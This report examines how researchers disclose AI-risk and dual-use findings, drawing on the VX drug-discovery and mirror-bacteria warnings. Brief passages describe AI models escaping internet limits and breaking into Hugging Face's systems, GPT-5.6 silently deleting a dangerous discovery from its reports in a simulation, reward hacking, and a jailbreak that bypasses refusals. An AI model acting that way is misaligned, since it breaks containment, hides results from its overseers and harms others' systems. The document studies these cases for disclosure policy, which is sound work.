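# Telling Governments Privately or Publishing Openly: How to Disclose AI-Risk Findings, and Why Non-Urgent Threats Get Little Policy Attention

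## What is a sensitive AI-risk finding, and who can be told about it?

An AI-risk finding is a result, a test or an observed event suggesting that an AI system could cause serious harm, or help someone cause it. The finder is the person or organisation that holds it, usually an AI company's staff, an outside evaluator, an academic or a government tester. Finders publish much of what they learn, mostly without trouble. A finding becomes sensitive when the same information would help one person prevent the harm and another cause it, and the finder then has to decide whom to tell. Biologists, cryptographers and nuclear physicists faced this problem before AI researchers did.

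In a hypothetical case, two university researchers are testing how well a commercial AI model tutors biology students. They accidentally find a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals. They also discover that the model is very effective for teaching beginners once its refusals are bypassed. In a test using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, a dozen beginners who had the model's help did far better than a dozen who had only textbooks. The researchers see no sign that anyone has misused either finding. The company has an address for security reports, one of the researchers knows somebody at a ministry, and a conference deadline is nine days away.

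*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo proposing a national reporting system to the US Congress, describes much the same choice for an AI company, which could tell the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. The two researchers can't patch the model because it isn't theirs, so they can only tell someone or keep the finding to themselves.

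### Four kinds of finding

The pair have two separate findings, and different people can act on each. The model coaches beginners so well that this is a dangerous capability, and a certain wording defeats its refusals, which is a flaw in a safeguard. Other finders have evidence of an incident, where something has already gone wrong, or a scientific result that has harmful uses of its own.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do or teach. Its developer can respond most directly, by limiting who may use the model, pausing its release, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run). In September 2026, Google limited access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, by withholding it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Coordinated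 Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US clearinghouse that would collect reports of such capabilities and pass them to those who can act, and it lists what groups other than the developer could do. Governments could test whether rival models have the same ability and harden critical infrastructure against it. Firms that make DNA to order could screen requests more closely, and companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the model. All of these responses take time, and they work only if the people who would misuse the capability either don't know about it or can't get access to a model that has it.

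With a flaw in a safeguard, the developer usually matters more than anyone else. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a fault that came to light only after release. A quiet word to the company looks like the obvious course there. It isn't always enough. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety identified a class of attacks that worked broadly across language models, so telling one company would have left the others exposed. Nor can a company mend copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Partly for the first of these reasons, six large developers agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws, threats to their models and capabilities of concern, an arrangement that the Frontier Model Forum's *Information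 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes. (The Forum is the industry body to which all six belong.)

An incident changes who needs to know, because somebody may already have been harmed. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, that year, OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could contain its own models, but Hugging Face had to secure its servers, and other developers running similar models had reason to check their own containment measures. Evaluators from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working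 out how the models had behaved. People harmed by an incident also have a claim to hear about it, whether or not they can fix anything.

An AI system can produce a scientific result with harmful uses, and switching off the system would not remove the danger, because it lies in the result. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security relies, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so AI developers can't patch them. The remedy is for everyone who relies on the affected cryptography to replace it, which involves governments, software suppliers, other scientists who can check the replacements, and eventually much of the public.

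Results like these are usually dual use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm, though some US regulations use the term for goods with both commercial and military applications. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reports that many of the 66 experts interviewed for it complained that definitions of dangerous AI capabilities are too vague, which leaves companies unsure what to report. Work in biology suggests that some vagueness will remain. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that no clear line separates dangerous facts from harmless ones. Even an explanation of how a common drug works could help someone adapt a germ to resist it.

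### Who can be told

The most restrictive option is to tell nobody, by withholding the result or destroying it. The finder may be an AI model. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI models acted as research agents that had made and verified a dangerous discovery. Each model could send one report to its organisation, and the prompt warned that such reports often leak to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the episodes it deleted the result without saying so. Three other models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always admitted it when they did. The warning about the military was a strong hint, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary research work. If the danger is real, deleting the result keeps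 it from people who might have defended against it and from anyone with the authority to decide what to do.

The next audience is the developer, but a report may go no further than the team whose work it criticises. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators working inside AI companies report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and that serious or unresolved problems go on to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, when the company's own governance has failed, the evaluator could send the government a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be less willing to give evaluators access if those evaluators can report to the government.

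Companies also hold findings about themselves and mostly choose which to share, though laws in some places now limit that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer's aim to "share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. The policy scored 50% on that point because the company decides what any such report contains.

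A vetted group is wider than a government office and much narrower than the public. It might include trusted researchers, rival developers, important suppliers and several agencies. A finder can also tell the public, either in full or with details removed. For the inspections that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the least informative option is to announce only that a review took place, and they worry that readers would take this as evidence that the company's practices were sound. The most informative option is to publish a detailed report with methods and evidence, which outsiders can check.

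"Private or public" therefore bundles together several choices. The finder picks an audience, a level of detail and a date, and can pick differently for each part of the same finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* works this out for tests of what AI models can do in biology:

| Part of the finding | Who should normally get it |
|---|---|
| Research question, general method, headline results, limitations | The public |
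| Full account of how an attack might go, detailed methods, detailed analysis | Trusted networks, including relevant agencies |
| A specific weakness in a specific model | Those who can act on it, such as the developer or national security bodies, until someone fixes it or a set period passes (12 months, for example) |

A test's results can change which row an item belongs in. Evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if the name would point readers to an unguarded model that could significantly increase biological risk. If the model is already public, the brief leans towards naming it so that outside security experts can help. When a test concludes that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, some experts want more openness about every item, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and the details probably reveal less sensitive information. The Forum's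 tiers deserve some suspicion as a neutral standard, because its members are the companies whose models are being tested, and keeping weaknesses private spares them embarrassment as well as protecting the public. But the tiers do show convincingly that parts of one finding can need different levels of disclosure.

Under this scheme, the two researchers would send the exact wording to the company today and the full results of the beginners' trial to officials and a few specialists. They would give the conference a short paper saying that the trial took place and roughly what it found. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar split for models that companies use only in-house, with a redacted, high-level public report and a fuller private one for evaluators or regulators. Of the three choices, timing is the hardest to correct, because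 a finder can always tell more people later but can't take back what they have already disclosed.

### The fact and the method

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the subject its central term in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do damage.

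Bostrom then distinguished several forms of such information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without details. For example, the thought that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a danger that is already in the open literature, because an adversary with a huge number of possible ways to do harm then learns which ones worry the experts. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and started a programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own.

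These distinctions are the reason to separate the existence of a danger from the method for producing it. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their cryptographic discoveries. They announced that the weaknesses exist and that the post-quantum standards (newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) are unaffected. A bank can act on that announcement without knowing the companies' methods, which they will not publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

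How much the split protects depends on the finding. If the two researchers announced that some wording defeats the model's refusals, they would reveal almost nothing, since people who attack these models already assume this. The danger is in the wording itself. With a mathematical result, much of the danger may lie in the announcement. An expert who hears that a weakness exists, and that two laboratories found it separately with the help of AI, learns that the search is worthwhile and that AI models are good at it. Testing methods can also be more dangerous to disclose than the test results. *The Singapore Consensus* treats some assessment of dangerous capabilities as work that rival parties could usefully share, but warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive.

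Clumsy secrecy isn't a safe default either. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers a rather dull book, made it a bestseller.

### Emergencies and non-urgent threats

In an emergency, harm is under way or likely within days. A non-urgent threat is serious, but nobody can say when it will happen or how likely it is. The OECD's terms "incident" and "hazard" draw a similar but not identical distinction, since a hazard might cause harm tomorrow or in ten years.

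In an emergency, choosing how to disclose a finding is often unpleasant but fairly simple. If a model were breaking into hospital networks, the finder would first call whoever could stop it and think about publishing later. Publishing a warning would also reveal less than usual, because at least one attacker would already have the method. When a threat isn't urgent, the finder may be the only person who knows the method, so it is still worth keeping secret, but there is no visible harm to prompt anyone to act.

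Reporting systems also tend to sort by urgency. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might reserve escalation to government for cases such as legal violations or "imminent threats to safety". The Frontier Model Forum expects near-misses and early warning signs to fall below the threshold for formal incident reports, and would route them through voluntary sharing. Both rules are sensible, since officials could easily receive more reports than they can handle. But together they leave the two researchers with no category for a finding that is too serious for a newsletter but has not yet led to an incident.

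Even the word "immediate" can mislead. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, advised an immediate transition to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses behind the warning "aren't an immediate threat to the public". CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) treated the joint statement as strong evidence that no collapse was close, but noted that the companies still wanted everyone to migrate faster. These positions are compatible because the harm may be a long way off and the repair work will also take a long time. Constantin reports that the two companies expect to switch their own systems by mid-2027. A finder who waits for the threat to become urgent may leave too little time to fix it.

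The hazard may also change while the finder waits, for example if a technique needed for misuse is about to become much cheaper. Lewis and colleagues advise finders to consider how a hazard is likely to change as well as its present size, and to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. They add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. Withholding details out of caution can keep that information from emerging, because other people can't check the finding. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not stop, and withheld its genetic sequence. That severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

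## What happened when scientists published a warning?

In March 2022, four authors published a short article about an AI model that a drug company had used to design nerve agents. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about a type of bacterium that nobody has yet made. Both groups considered that publishing might help someone do harm, but published anyway. Enough time has passed to see who responded.

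### The drug company and the nerve agent

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for medicines, typically for rare diseases that larger firms ignore. In 2021 the organisers of Spiez Convergence invited it to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI drug discovery. The Swiss government set up this conference series to spot scientific advances that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, admit that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", although the company had already worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

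Sean Ekins, the chief executive, needed an example quickly. On August 27, 2021, sixteen days before the conference opened, he emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina and suggested VX, the nerve agent that killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), a slide deck he later presented to a US security agency, reproduces the email. VX came to mind because the company was already studying how the body breaks down nerve agents, with funding from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense.

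The company's model normally steers away from toxic molecules. Urbina set it to favour them, and in under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules. These included VX, many other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules, some of which the model predicted would be more toxic than VX. The company did not make or test any of them.

Both men said in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), a radio documentary, that they had thought about deleting the file and saying nothing. But the software and data they had used were close to what anyone could get for free, so other people could do the same thing and perhaps already had. A warning might help governments and companies prepare, but it might also, as Urbina put it, "inspire instead of prevent". They decided to disclose the danger but withhold the specifics.

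People at the conference, which was held online and closed to the public, heard about the finding first. The conference's regular participants include government officials who work on arms control, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), an account by some of the organisers. After the talk, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi joined Ekins and Urbina as co-authors. Lentzos is a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Invernizzi is an arms-control expert at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute that co-organises the conference. The laboratory reviewed and approved the article before it was submitted to a journal, so at least one government knew of the finding months before the public did.

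Publication took five months. *Science* rejected the article, so the authors submitted it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had already chosen to leave out details, but Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the editors and reviewers asked them to remove more. The reviewers could see a description of the method that was withheld from readers. Ekins found it hard to cut so much without becoming "super vague". The journal then released the article early by mistake. The authors had planned to give reporters an agreed release date, but they learned from blogs that the article was out. As an apology, the journal made it free to read for a month.

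Ekins says he published because he wanted people in the field to think about misuse before they made the molecules their AI proposed. Drug companies were under pressure to make them to prove that their AI worked. Toxicity data, molecule-designing software and adequate computers were also widely available, and some of the people using them might have no one to raise an ethical objection. Ekins did not claim to have a policy to offer. He told Radiolab's presenter that people had to know misuse was possible before they could prepare for it.

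The White House contacted the authors only after publication. That same month, the authors briefed staff from its Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council by video. Ekins had the impression that the officials feared he was about to release everything. They asked whether the information was locked away, and it was encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. They then asked for the data. Ekins refused, and he recalls them replying that they would have to accept that.

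Ekins also refused the scientists who asked. He told Radiolab that handing over the list would be "like a red flag to a bull", because chemists would work out which molecules were easiest to make and then make them, and he did not want to be responsible for that. The presenter added that the US government employs the kind of experts who could turn such a list into weapons. But Ekins refused everyone, without the sort of vetting that the Paraphrase Project later set up for research on AI-designed proteins. His refusal left the list with a small company and no outside oversight, which is odd if the molecules are as dangerous as he fears. It also kept anyone else from checking the predictions or preparing treatments, much as withholding the botulinum sequence had done.

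In June 2022 Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, a club of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. In August the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had been funding the company's nerve-agent research, invited him to present. The FBI also telephoned him, and in 2023 he went to Brazil on behalf of the State Department. One organisation asked him what risks to look for when testing a language model and how to measure them. Most of the results Ekins lists are briefings, workshops and enquiries like these, and he lists no rule that anyone adopted because of the article. He and his co-authors later published ten recommendations, which he presented on a slide with the added line "Self regulation, anyone?" The recommendations included ethics training for computing students, restricted access to software, and regulation.

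Ekins wrote that the article would probably have received less attention "at another time". It came out shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, and he thought people paid more attention because a country with a record of using chemical weapons was waging a war.

That remark limits what the case can show about the two routes. Arms-control specialists heard about the finding in September 2021, and the White House called in March 2022, after the article came out. This is only weak evidence that open publication reaches senior officials faster than a closed meeting, because the people at Spiez monitor weapons treaties, and alerting Washington to an AI problem wasn't obviously their job. A confidential briefing to the right office might have worked as well as the article, or the office might have ignored it without a war in the news. In *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*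 (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast recorded five months after publication, the two authors discuss why governments need to be more proactive about regulating machine-learning software. They still thought governments were doing too little, even though their article had by then received plenty of official attention.

### Was the warning worth much?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the article "a little bit too alarmist". The experiment showed that a computer can identify new molecules, which in her view is a long way from making a weapon. She compared the list of molecules to the ingredients for a cake, which are of little use to somebody who can't bake. A chemist would still have to make the molecules, which takes time, money and a lot of skill. Even known chemicals are hard to work with,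 and scientists who tried to make them slightly more harmful very often failed.

Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, largely agree. They describe the work as a wake-up call but point out that older chemical weapons are easier to make than new ones, so an attacker has little reason to start from a computer's suggestions. The treaty would also ban any new molecule used as a weapon. They recall that 3D printing once caused similar alarm because it seemed to offer a way to evade export controls on equipment, and that it has not developed as people feared.

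Radiolab's presenter replied that expert chemists do exist, but a state that has them can already make VX. The new molecules would matter mainly to a state that wanted a poison nobody could recognise or treat, which was one of Ekins's worries. That concern is real, but much narrower than the idea that anyone with a laptop can now make nerve agents.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, publishing was both safer and less useful than the authors thought. An attacker gained little from learning that a computer can list toxic molecules, because producing the list was never the hard part. For the same reason, officials who read the article as news of an imminent threat overestimated it. A more modest finding survives her objection. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of AI in cancer research, notes that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone could redirect a drug-design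 model, but not how toxic the molecules really are. That information is useful to companies that sell such software and to officials who need to notice if the later steps become easier. It would have justified a calmer article, which the press and the White House might well have ignored.

Ekins seems to have mixed feelings too. In a later version of his slides, he writes that publishing increased engagement with dual use, and then asks, "should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing risks and benefits before starting such work, though in 2021 he had only sixteen days to prepare a talk.

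### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things, including DNA and proteins, can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, and mirror life would use the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains why biologists are alarmed. Antibiotics and human antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not detect it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with very little to stop it. Nobody can build one yet, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

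People had warned about mirror life in public before. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a presentation to a US workshop on mirror biology, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science*. The letter's author expected mirror life to have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life and advised scientists to think it through before starting. *Wired* raised a similar worry in 2010. Neither warning stopped the work. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

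A University of Minnesota biologist who had been working towards mirror cells explains in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) how researchers could miss the danger. Each worked on a small part of the problem, and the biologist was trying to make mirror versions of some of the cell's large molecules. The team lacked the expertise to judge the effects on ecosystems or human health, and no procedure existed to bring it in. The biologist joined the early conversations about the danger only because of unrelated work on biosafety. Participants could not think of a reliable way to make mirror organisms safe, and concluded that nobody should ever create them. The biologist then stopped working towards mirror cells and began arguing against the research.

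Scientists also discussed this warning among themselves before they took it to the public. On December 12, 2024, they published an article in *Science* together with a 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024). The 38 authors worked in nine countries and included experts in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genetics research centre. They said plainly that the threat was not imminent. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they mainly asked funders to commit not to support mirror-life research and scientists to pause it while a wider discussion takes place.

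Unusually, the technical report has a short section, "Rationale for Public Release", explaining why its authors thought they should publish. They concede that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it, but give two reasons for doing so in this case.

The first is that well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create the danger. Many academics had long wanted to make mirror life, and funders had supported them. If nobody objected, ordinary research would probably produce it eventually, and could then do irreversible harm by accident. Researchers might give the bacteria some of their most dangerous features for innocent reasons, such as making them easier to grow. A private warning to a few officials would not have reached all these people, who could hardly avoid a danger they didn't know about.

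Their second reason concerns people who would do harm on purpose. Building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. A malicious group could not do that unless legitimate researchers did most of the work first, perhaps without realising whom they were helping. Warning those researchers and their funders would take that help away, while telling the group very little it could use in the near term. The authors thought that scientists could keep mirror bacteria hard to build for a long time by leaving certain key components undeveloped and monitoring some critical materials. Because ordinary scientific progress makes the task easier, they wanted the discussion to begin early.

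A RAND scientist, also replying in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, builds on the second reason, arguing that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the basic research themselves, so "the way to stop them is to not do their work for them". On this view, legitimate research has to stop so far short of a mirror organism that nobody else can cover the remaining distance, even if that means giving up some useful medicines. Pausing at agreed points to deliberate before going further isn't enough.

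Much of the rationale depends on the words "near term". Scientists have already made several mirror parts, and Ireland quotes a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers that further progress could cut the cost and let more people try. Publication will prove to be the right choice only if scientists keep heeding the request to hold back. If they don't, in twenty years a malicious reader would have both the idea and an easier way to carry it out, and the 299 pages would look less harmless.

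Governments are a harder case than terrorist groups because some could pay for a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that mirror life would make a controllable weapon among the reasons someone might pursue it. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described, and Japan's reaction to the Geneva protocols is the discouraging precedent. Kalra and colleagues still oppose secrecy. The materials and skills are spread around the world, so they think secrecy would fail and, in the meantime, make rival powers more suspicious of each other. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. Their argument seems right for this case, because mirror life could destroy the crops and population of the country that made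 it, and a government is more likely to see that this makes it a poor weapon if its scientists have read the evidence.

### What funders, scientists and governments did

Funders were the first to act. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several in the United States have confirmed that they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, or have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. The UK's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. By July 2026, Ireland knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism. That is good news, but weaker than it sounds, because nobody was close to building one in 2024 either and a secret project would not show up. Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have said they aim to make a mirror cell.

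Participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

Some of this momentum came from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation with money and staff that exists to keep the discussion going. The funder Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for the technical report, supported the Fund along with several other donors. The Fund asked the US National Academies to hold the September 2025 workshop at which Smith spoke. It also provides the secretariat for an international group of experts, described in Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, that is drafting recommendations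 for governments and scientific institutions. Filippa Lentzos, from the VX article, is a member of the group. The 1992 letter had neither such an organisation nor hundreds of pages of evidence behind it, and either difference might explain why the later warning did better.

International bodies have mostly issued explanations and advice. The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

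National governments have been slower. By July 2026 the UK government was at least commenting on how to govern mirror life, according to the biosecurity newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). But at the end of that month, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments "have not yet articulated policy responses" and that few people outside specialist circles knew about the subject. In November 2026, almost two years after the warning, RAND was still introducing the subject to officials who might meet the term in a briefing. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) explains what mirror life is and how someone might create it, so that policy discussions can start from accurate facts.

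Some of this delay was planned. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. That order is reasonable with at least a decade to act, but if the voluntary stage goes well, officials may feel they can postpone the rest. In their proposed US strategy, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning sign, because there may be few reliable ones before the first organism exists, and by then containment may be impossible. They therefore want work on legislation and treaties, which take years, to begin alongside the voluntary measures.

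### Why the two warnings had different results

"Confronting risks of mirror life" had a great advantage in its audience. The people who most needed to hear the warning were a fairly small community of biologists and their funders, who read *Science* and could reduce the danger by declining to pursue or fund the research. Once they were persuaded, much of what was immediately needed had been done, with or without a law.

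Ekins had no such audience, because the tools he was worried about were already available and anyone could use them without a grant or a laboratory. Drug companies could guard their own software, as his did, but the free alternatives would remain. Any wider remedy would probably need governments or the people who distribute the software, and the article contained no specific request to either. A finding about a commercial AI model falls between the two cases. The model's developer is easy to identify and can act quickly, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

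The details also carried different risks. The mirror-life scientists could publish hundreds of pages because nobody in 2024 could have used them to build a mirror bacterium. Ekins and his colleagues had to cut a short article several times and lock up the list, because their experiment worked with existing tools. Even the headline gave readers something to try, and Ekins conceded to Radiolab that the article had told people how to do it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection makes this less worrying for chemical weapons, because so much skilled work remains after the computer has finished. The same objection would be less reassuring for a finding in computer security, where an attacker may need only the code.

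Neither warning had produced a binding rule by the time these accounts appeared. The White House called about VX within the month, although arms-control experts considered the danger limited. Mirror life could be a catastrophe for the whole planet, yet RAND was still explaining the basics to officials two years later. The war probably accounts for part of this difference, which fits the theory that sudden, visible events do more than expert reports to bring a problem to officials' attention. The mirror-life warning nevertheless changed more of what people do, because it reached funders who could refuse a grant.

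None of these accounts describes anyone using either publication to cause harm. This is almost no evidence that the mirror bacteria warning was safe to publish, since the technology doesn't exist yet. It is mildly reassuring at best about the VX article, because anyone who took the idea from it and failed, or is still trying, would have no reason to mention it.

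## How can the harm of publishing be weighed against the harm of silence?

Ekins and the mirror-life scientists had to decide whether to publish their warnings without knowing who would read them or what those readers would do. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed frameworks to make such decisions more rigorous. These frameworks are more useful for identifying what to estimate than for making the estimates, and most of the disagreement is about the estimates.

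### Harms, benefits and the people who would use a finding

Bostrom's typology, the source of the terms data hazard, idea hazard and attention hazard, is the broadest of them. It lists about thirty ways in which true information can do damage, from giving an enemy a blueprint to spoiling the end of a film. Someone who discovers a risk can use it as a checklist, because it includes harms that are easy to miss when thinking only about terrorists following instructions. One is the template hazard, in which people learn bad behaviour by imitating an example. Bostrom had human role models in mind, but AI models learn from examples too. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that training a model on text about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating the test) can lead the model to do it. The post says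 one possible lesson is to keep new ideas about how AI might go wrong off the public internet and tell only people who are well placed to act. The drawback is that researchers outside the leading groups would no longer hear about risks they could be working on.

Deciding whether to publish requires weighing the benefits against the harms, which Bostrom deliberately didn't do. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance is also dangerous, and frequently more so. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, and then saying more may help. The VX article may be an example, if officials heard about the list of molecules but not about how hard the molecules are to make.

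Lewis and colleagues come closer to saying how to decide. They advise biologists to predict, before starting a project, whether it will produce hazardous information, to consider how much that information would help people with good and bad intentions, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad intentions.

The harm of publishing depends on who the likely attackers are. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, a finder can share an easily discovered hazard widely, because those states probably know it already or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, the same publication is risky, because a lot of them would never have discovered the hazard themselves. Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which one piece matters less when many others are missing and the hardest piece to discover matters most.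 Information is also more hazardous when it can replace something else that an attacker lacks. This matters for the two researchers and their AI tutor, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reassurance about VX relied on the skill needed to make the molecules, and a model that coaches beginners well might supply some of that skill.

People who accept the advice to disadvantage attackers can still disagree about whether publishing a particular finding does so. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper showing that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone would alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues think the work gave a motivated attacker a fairly large part of what they would need. They say the argument for raising the alarm may have needed to be stronger than usual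 because the worst case threatened civilisation. But some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might otherwise do something similar without realising the danger. The mirror-life scientists later made the same argument about their own field.

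Bird flu poses a further difficulty because a dangerous strain could also evolve naturally. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious in a mammal. Publishing the mutations would help anyone who wanted to build such a virus, but it would also show the people who monitor natural strains what to look for. A US advisory board recommended against publishing this work and a similar paper, but Fouchier had already given his talk. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire by publicising the hazard, so a finder who wants secrecy needs to choose it early.

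### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked this question about AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Earlier that year, OpenAI had started an argument by withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2. AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. The software's maker can usually write a fix and send it to every user, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry.

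Shevlane and Dafoe reply that nobody should assume the same of AI research. The balance depends on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible, which it may not be for some uses of AI. If a published method makes it easy to imitate anyone's voice, for instance, no software update can make people harder to fool. Their framework compares only how much a paper helps misuse with how much it helps protection, so a paper that helps misuse more could still be worth publishing for its other scientific or economic benefits.

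Later work has refined the question but not settled it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance between harmful and protective uses of AI unclear and often contentious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds many open questions, though it cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

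*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading dual-use technology that mainly helps defenders and restricting technology that mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. But the same flaw can belong in either category, depending on whose software has it. The web browser Chrome can recover quickly from a published flaw because it updates itself frequently. Critical infrastructure is updated slowly, and an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders have missed. Publishing a flaw could therefore do little harm to people browsing the web but endanger a water company.

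*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations that are slow to update. It notes that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, publishing one more may add little harm, but only while attackers remain short of capacity, and AI is an obvious way for them to get more. The paper also reports Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complicated ones. In his view, AI may speed up the discovery of flaws but may also help defenders design systems with fewer of them.

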